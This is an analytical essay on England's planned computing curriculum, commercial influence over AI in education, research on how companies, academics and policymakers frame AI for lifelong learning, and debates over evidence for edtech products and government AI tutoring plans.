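England's government has moved more slowly than it planned on the new school curriculum. In June 2026 the education minister Georgia Gould told Parliament, in the written answer *Curriculum* (2026), that a consultation would open in September. Tes reported the delay in *National curriculum consultation delayed until ‘later this year’* (2026). The Department for Education opened the consultation, *Education for all* (2026), on 30 November, with draft content for the new Computing GCSE. Ministers intend to publish the final curriculum in summer 2027, and schools are due to start teaching it in September 2028.

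Under plans reported in *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* (Woollacott, 2026), children as young as five would learn to spot misinformation. Secondary pupils would learn to recognise bias and understand how algorithms and AI-generated content affect the information they see. The Computing GCSE would combine programming with practical work on data, AI and making digital products. These plans encourage criticality somewhat, and the practical work could include the design projects Eynon wants. But the education secretary, Lucy Powell, described the aim as equipping young people for "their fast-changing future", and said they would be better able to "navigate" its technology.

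Eynon had asked for academics, charities and above all teachers to help write the new curriculum, because "commercial voices have been too prominent" in the past. Computing at School announced in *New computing curriculum will teach AI awareness and digital literacy* (2026) that the department had chosen BCS, the professional body for IT workers, to lead the computing draft. BCS is not a technology company, and in its own notice of the same title it promises to draw on the experience of teachers as well as digital professionals. But BCS also says there that its 70,000 members depend on a good "talent pipeline", so it has an interest in lessons that prepare pupils for technology jobs.

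Pupils had some say through the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity, which held focus groups and teacher workshops with the University of Cambridge in spring 2026. The foundation's *What students and teachers in England want from a computing curriculum* introduces six priorities for reform based on these sessions. People who think the draft teaches pupils only to cope with AI can respond to the department until 7 February 2027.

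## Who should set the rules for AI in education

Eynon's worry about commercial voices in computing education goes back to *Becoming digitally literate*, whose third recommendation was to rethink the role of companies in digital skills policy. Eynon pointed to the Digital Skills Partnership, through which the British government worked with companies and charities to train adults. Google, BT, Cisco, HP, IBM and Lloyds Banking Group were prominent members. Companies gave advice, invested money and helped to measure the results. Lloyds, for example, published one of the surveys that tracked the nation's progress. The partnership's priorities included the needs of local and national economies, but its documents had much less on how to teach the skills or attract adults to courses.

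Eynon writes that commercial interest is "likely" to be part of the reason for the narrow definition of digital skills. She also blames the priorities of the culture and business departments, which had led most of the work. A bank benefits when customers can use its website, but that doesn't show that it changed the policy. Eynon cites research by Stephen Ball and others on how companies have shaped education policy, but has no drafts or minutes that show a company shaping this one. Officials could have arrived at the same definition alone, since the government also saves money when people fill in forms online. A researcher could test this by comparing early drafts of the national standards with what companies asked for, to see whose wording made it into the final version.

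### Three ideas of what AI is for

Eynon and Young interviewed 34 prominent people about AI and lifelong learning. Twelve worked in industry, 12 were academics and 10 worked in government or for policy bodies such as the OECD. Most of the industry interviewees were in the United States and most of the policymakers in the UK. The researchers asked interviewees what AI offered their sector, how they defined it and who was leading the work, and compared the answers with policy documents and company websites.

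They analysed the interviews using a theory called the social construction of technology. According to this theory, groups can see the same technology as quite different things, and its eventual design depends partly on which group's view prevails. A technological frame is a group's shared understanding of what a technology is and what it is for.

The academics came from a field that had been building teaching software for more than 30 years. They saw AI as a methodology, a way to find out how people learn and to help them learn better. A typical system in this field contains models of the subject, of what the learner knows or misunderstands, and of how to teach, and it uses all three to choose the next task. The academics disagreed about which theory of learning to build into these systems, and one dismissed the usual approach as "spoon-feeding".

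Eynon and Young called the companies' frame "legend", meaning an old and popular story with some truth in it. Industry interviewees admitted that the term AI helped to sell products, though they also pointed to real advances in algorithms and data. The companies built simpler systems than the academics did because they needed something reliable that customers would pay for. One industry interviewee measured success by how well the system performed, and added that "ultimately revenues are the best version".

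Policymakers used AI as "rhetoric" to present their education systems as modern, but had few specific investments or regulations to match. One said, "There isn't much policy around it."

Eynon and Young expected the companies' framing to prevail, even if the groups worked together more. Few of the academics' systems reached ordinary learners, because the systems were complex and the academics who made them had few links with industry. Policymakers largely left the market to decide what to build. One policy interviewee said big corporations persuaded governments that technology would solve their educational problems, which often led to great waste. Eynon and Young feared that this would produce narrow training for work and leave out people's personal and democratic reasons for learning.

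Researchers, like companies, can take a narrow view of AI. *How AI Works* (Palenski, Hills and colleagues, 2024), a review that Eynon co-wrote, covers 49 academic papers on AI and lifelong learning outside formal education. In 25 of them, researchers treated AI mainly as a way to make people or learning more efficient, usually at work. Only 6 looked at how AI was changing people's work, learning and everyday lives more broadly. So giving academics more power over AI wouldn't necessarily broaden its purposes.

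### What the interviews can't settle

Eynon and Young want AI for lifelong learning to support a more democratic education, but they accept that their theory offers "no way of determining" that one frame is better than another. The interviews can show that companies and academics see AI differently, but the preference for democracy needs a separate argument. A reader could accept all the study's findings and still agree with one industry interviewee, who said that companies make what people will pay for, and that if people wanted to pay for other things, "then I think we'd see other things".

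One premise that would fill the gap is that people who have to live with a decision about education should have a say in it, whether or not they are the customer. This is easiest to defend in schools, where taxpayers buy the software and pupils can't choose it, and harder for an adult who can delete a language app the day after downloading it. A better argument for adults is that when an employer buys a course, the product has to please the employer, and an unemployed person with no money to spend has no influence on what companies make.

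The study also didn't include teachers or adult learners. Eynon and Young recommend bringing both into the debate, along with academics who study education's effects on society, but they can't tell us what these people would ask for. Some adults might want the short, job-related courses that companies already sell. A Google.org charitable fund paid for the study. This evidently didn't stop the researchers from criticising commercial influence, but it is the kind of tie that, by their own argument, readers should look for.

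According to the Oxford Internet Institute, researchers on the EdTech Equity Project have since interviewed 33 edtech companies and held workshops for teachers, developers, academics and policymakers.

### Proposals for government, schools and teachers

The project's *Practical principles for stakeholders*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, sets out what each group should do. It calls for government to regulate large technology companies more and to hold all providers accountable for the educational and social effects of their products. It also says government should change companies' incentives, for example by funding products that serve educational goals or favouring them in its purchasing rules.

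These are policy directions rather than draft laws, and accountability for "social effects" would be hard to enforce as it stands. A company can reasonably be held responsible for software that puts a pupil in the wrong ability group, but not for a school's exam results, which also depend on teaching, attendance and life at home. A law would have to specify the harms and who investigates them.

The researchers tell schools that "procurement is power" and encourage them to turn down popular products that don't fit their values. But *Equity in EdTech* (Goddard and Bekirsky, 2025) reports that, according to companies, schools were asking for better results and value for money, not equity. Most of the companies also lacked the detailed data needed to tell whether their products disadvantaged some pupils, and many regarded data management and consent as the school's job. This resembles responsibilisation,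 except that the work falls on schools instead of individuals.

Goddard and Bekirsky expect equity to remain optional until education policy and performance measures include it. If they are right, schools' purchasing power will do little good until government acts.

The Oxford Internet Institute recommends professional autonomy for teachers, including the freedom to choose technology that suits their judgement and their pupils. To use this freedom well, teachers need to know how a product works, such as why it puts a pupil in a particular category, but companies tell them very little. The researchers found one product designed for a set amount of daily use, which didn't fit the school timetable. In other cases, finishing tasks or earning rewards had become more important than understanding the topic. Teachers are well placed to notice such problems. But if every teacher in a school chose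 a different platform, pupils and parents would have many passwords to remember, so it may be better for a whole department to decide.

### Whose evidence counts

The project also wants pupils and parents, as well as teachers, to have a say in what counts as evidence that a product is good. The British government is piloting the EdTech Evidence Board to "build confidence" in edtech products, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*. The Chartered College of Teaching worked with the Department for Education on the board's criteria. In *Reconfiguring EdTech Evidence*, their submission to the board, the Oxford researchers argued that schools lack good evidence about which products to buy. They asked for better research, a wider range of evidence and more weight for teachers' knowledge. They also wanted the board to recognise inequalities between schools.

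The project made a related case to Parliament's Education Committee, whose inquiry also covers children's digital rights, safeguarding and assessment. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New evidence submission* (2026), the researchers warned that technology could widen inequality and that evidence for many products was thin. They asked MPs to empower the education community to decide "how and why to use technology".

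The researchers criticise existing evaluations partly for being bad experiments. Many have no control group, or measure success by the product's own scores. But the researchers also don't want anyone to favour randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the product, over other kinds of evidence.

In July 2026, David Monis-Weston, who leads on edtech at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, gave MPs one good reason to want such trials (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Many promising early studies of AI tutors had counted only the children who used the tool properly. Those children did well, but they also tended to have more resilience and support. In a proper trial, researchers count everyone who was offered the tool, including those who gave up.

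Neil Selwyn, an education professor at Monash University, told the same session that nobody will ever find evidence that a technology improves results across a whole school system, because classrooms differ so much. A product that works in ten schools in Leeds may indeed not work in Cornwall. But a trial can still show that a product didn't help the pupils who were offered it, which would be useful to know before a thousand schools buy it.

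Kucirkova takes a middle position in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Evidence*, arguing for several kinds of evidence, all gathered with rigorous methods and collected over time. Continuing to collect evidence matters a great deal for AI, because a company may have replaced the model by the time a trial's results are published. Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession*, adds that better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. For example, a trial might show that software slightly raises maths scores, even though the school most needs another maths teacher.

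### An illustration: choosing an adaptive platform

Suppose a secondary school tries an adaptive maths platform for a term with 200 pupils aged 12 and 13. The company's dashboard shows that the 80 pupils who finished every task gained 12 marks on average, while the other 120 gained 4. The sales representative concludes that using the platform properly adds 8 marks.

The average gain for all 200 pupils is 7.2 marks. If the previous year's pupils gained 7 marks in the same term without the platform, a better estimate of its benefit is 0.2 marks. Hard-working pupils probably finish more tasks and learn more maths anyway. The two year groups may differ, but comparing them is much fairer than the company's comparison.

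The school would also learn things that don't show up in marks. Teachers might report that the software explains fractions differently from them. Pupils who read slowly might say they guess, and parents might ask who can see their children's answers. The school could then reject the platform, or ask the company for clearer explanations and separate results for weak readers. One school's custom may not be worth much to the company, but a trust that runs 40 schools would have more influence.

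The teachers and parents could not easily check how the company handles pupils' data. The EDDS Institute audited ten widely used platforms in the UK between September and December 2025 and concluded that the current approach gives no reliable assurance that such systems are safe, lawful or appropriate for children. The institute used its own verification framework, so it would be good for another auditor to repeat the work. But it makes sense for a national body to check safety and data protection once for everyone, and for schools to decide whether a platform suits their lessons.

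### What companies and national rules can offer

Companies have engineers, money and data about learners that education ministries and universities often lack. Officials who wrote rules without the companies' help might demand something impossible or miss a simple fix. Companies can also change products faster than governments change rules. But changing products quickly isn't enough. Monis-Weston told MPs that the barriers to using technology listed in a recent government report on edtech would have been familiar 20 years ago.

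Businesses also disagree with one another about what schools should teach. Patrick Milnes of the British Chambers of Commerce told the House of Commons Education Committee that employers wanted more involvement in skills education, which seems to be the opposite of what Eynon wants. But he wanted schools to teach critical thinking and problem-solving first and add the tools afterwards, rather than give lessons on how to use ChatGPT. That is closer to Eynon's view than the government's lists of tasks are. An employer looking for capable staff has different interests from a company selling software to schools, so limits on commercial influence should mostly apply to the sellers.

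The state can also make some products itself. John Roberts, interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials, said that 60,000 teachers had used its AI lesson planner, Aila. Oak's own evidence suggested that Aila saved its users about three hours a week, and an outside trial was due to report later in the year. Selwyn was less optimistic. In an Australian project, his team found that teachers worked hard to make AI's output usable and did not necessarily save time.

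Roberts also gave MPs a good example of why schools need common safety standards. A chatbot that helps with homework on *Romeo and Juliet* has to discuss the suicide of two young people. It needs to distinguish a question about the play from a sign that the pupil is in danger, and bring in an adult when necessary. Few schools could test for this, and it would be wasteful for thousands of them to try.

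Many school leaders seem to want more direction from government. The day after Eynon's panel gave evidence in September, Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reported that MPs had heard that leaders were struggling to respond to the growth of AI. Later that month the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, said schools "urgently need" a framework, according to Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026).

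Lucas (2026), in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report*, describes a call for Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, to downgrade schools with weak AI strategies. This could go too far, because a school might buy software it didn't want just to have something to show the inspector. Ofsted could avoid this by also accepting strategies that give good reasons for not using AI.

### Is industry leading policy now?

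The government's AI tutoring programme for disadvantaged pupils is a good test of the charge that industry leads policy. Roberts, the official responsible for the programme, told the House of Commons Education Committee that the education and technology departments run it and the prime minister's office sponsors it. The departments are designing the tools with eight providers.

On this account, government chose which pupils to help, and officials are helping with the design and gathering evidence. They are much more active than the policymakers Eynon and Young studied, and companies don't appear to be writing the policy. But the providers can influence official thinking about safety and good design before their competitors can. Roberts also didn't mention teachers, pupils or parents as partners in the design.

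An evaluation may well find that an AI tutor does better than no tutor at all, but ministers also need to know whether it does better than human tutors hired with the same money. Monis-Weston worried that schools struggling to recruit specialist teachers would get AI tutors instead, so that the pupils with the least support at home would also get less human help at school. Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London, described a small project in Manchester in which a teaching assistant uses the AI tutor to help the pupil. An evaluation could test that arrangement too.

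Ministers may not have settled on the kind of AI they want either. In November, answering a Conservative question, the minister Paul Waugh said schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Roberts had told MPs that a chatbot might not be the best form for a tutor, so the two positions may be compatible, but schools would need to know what separates an acceptable AI tutor from a chatbot.

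The charge applies more strongly to the government's plan to train workers in AI in partnership with technology companies. A company that sells an AI assistant has a commercial interest in people learning to use it rather than learning that they can do without it. This doesn't prove that the courses are biased, but an independent reviewer could check whether they cover errors, privacy and tasks for which AI is the wrong tool, and whether the examples use only the partners' products. The government could also ask organisations that don't sell AI to write the material on risks. There is a precedent in schools, where Oak worked with the Raspberry Pi Foundation on the digital literacy lessons that Oak released in June 2026.
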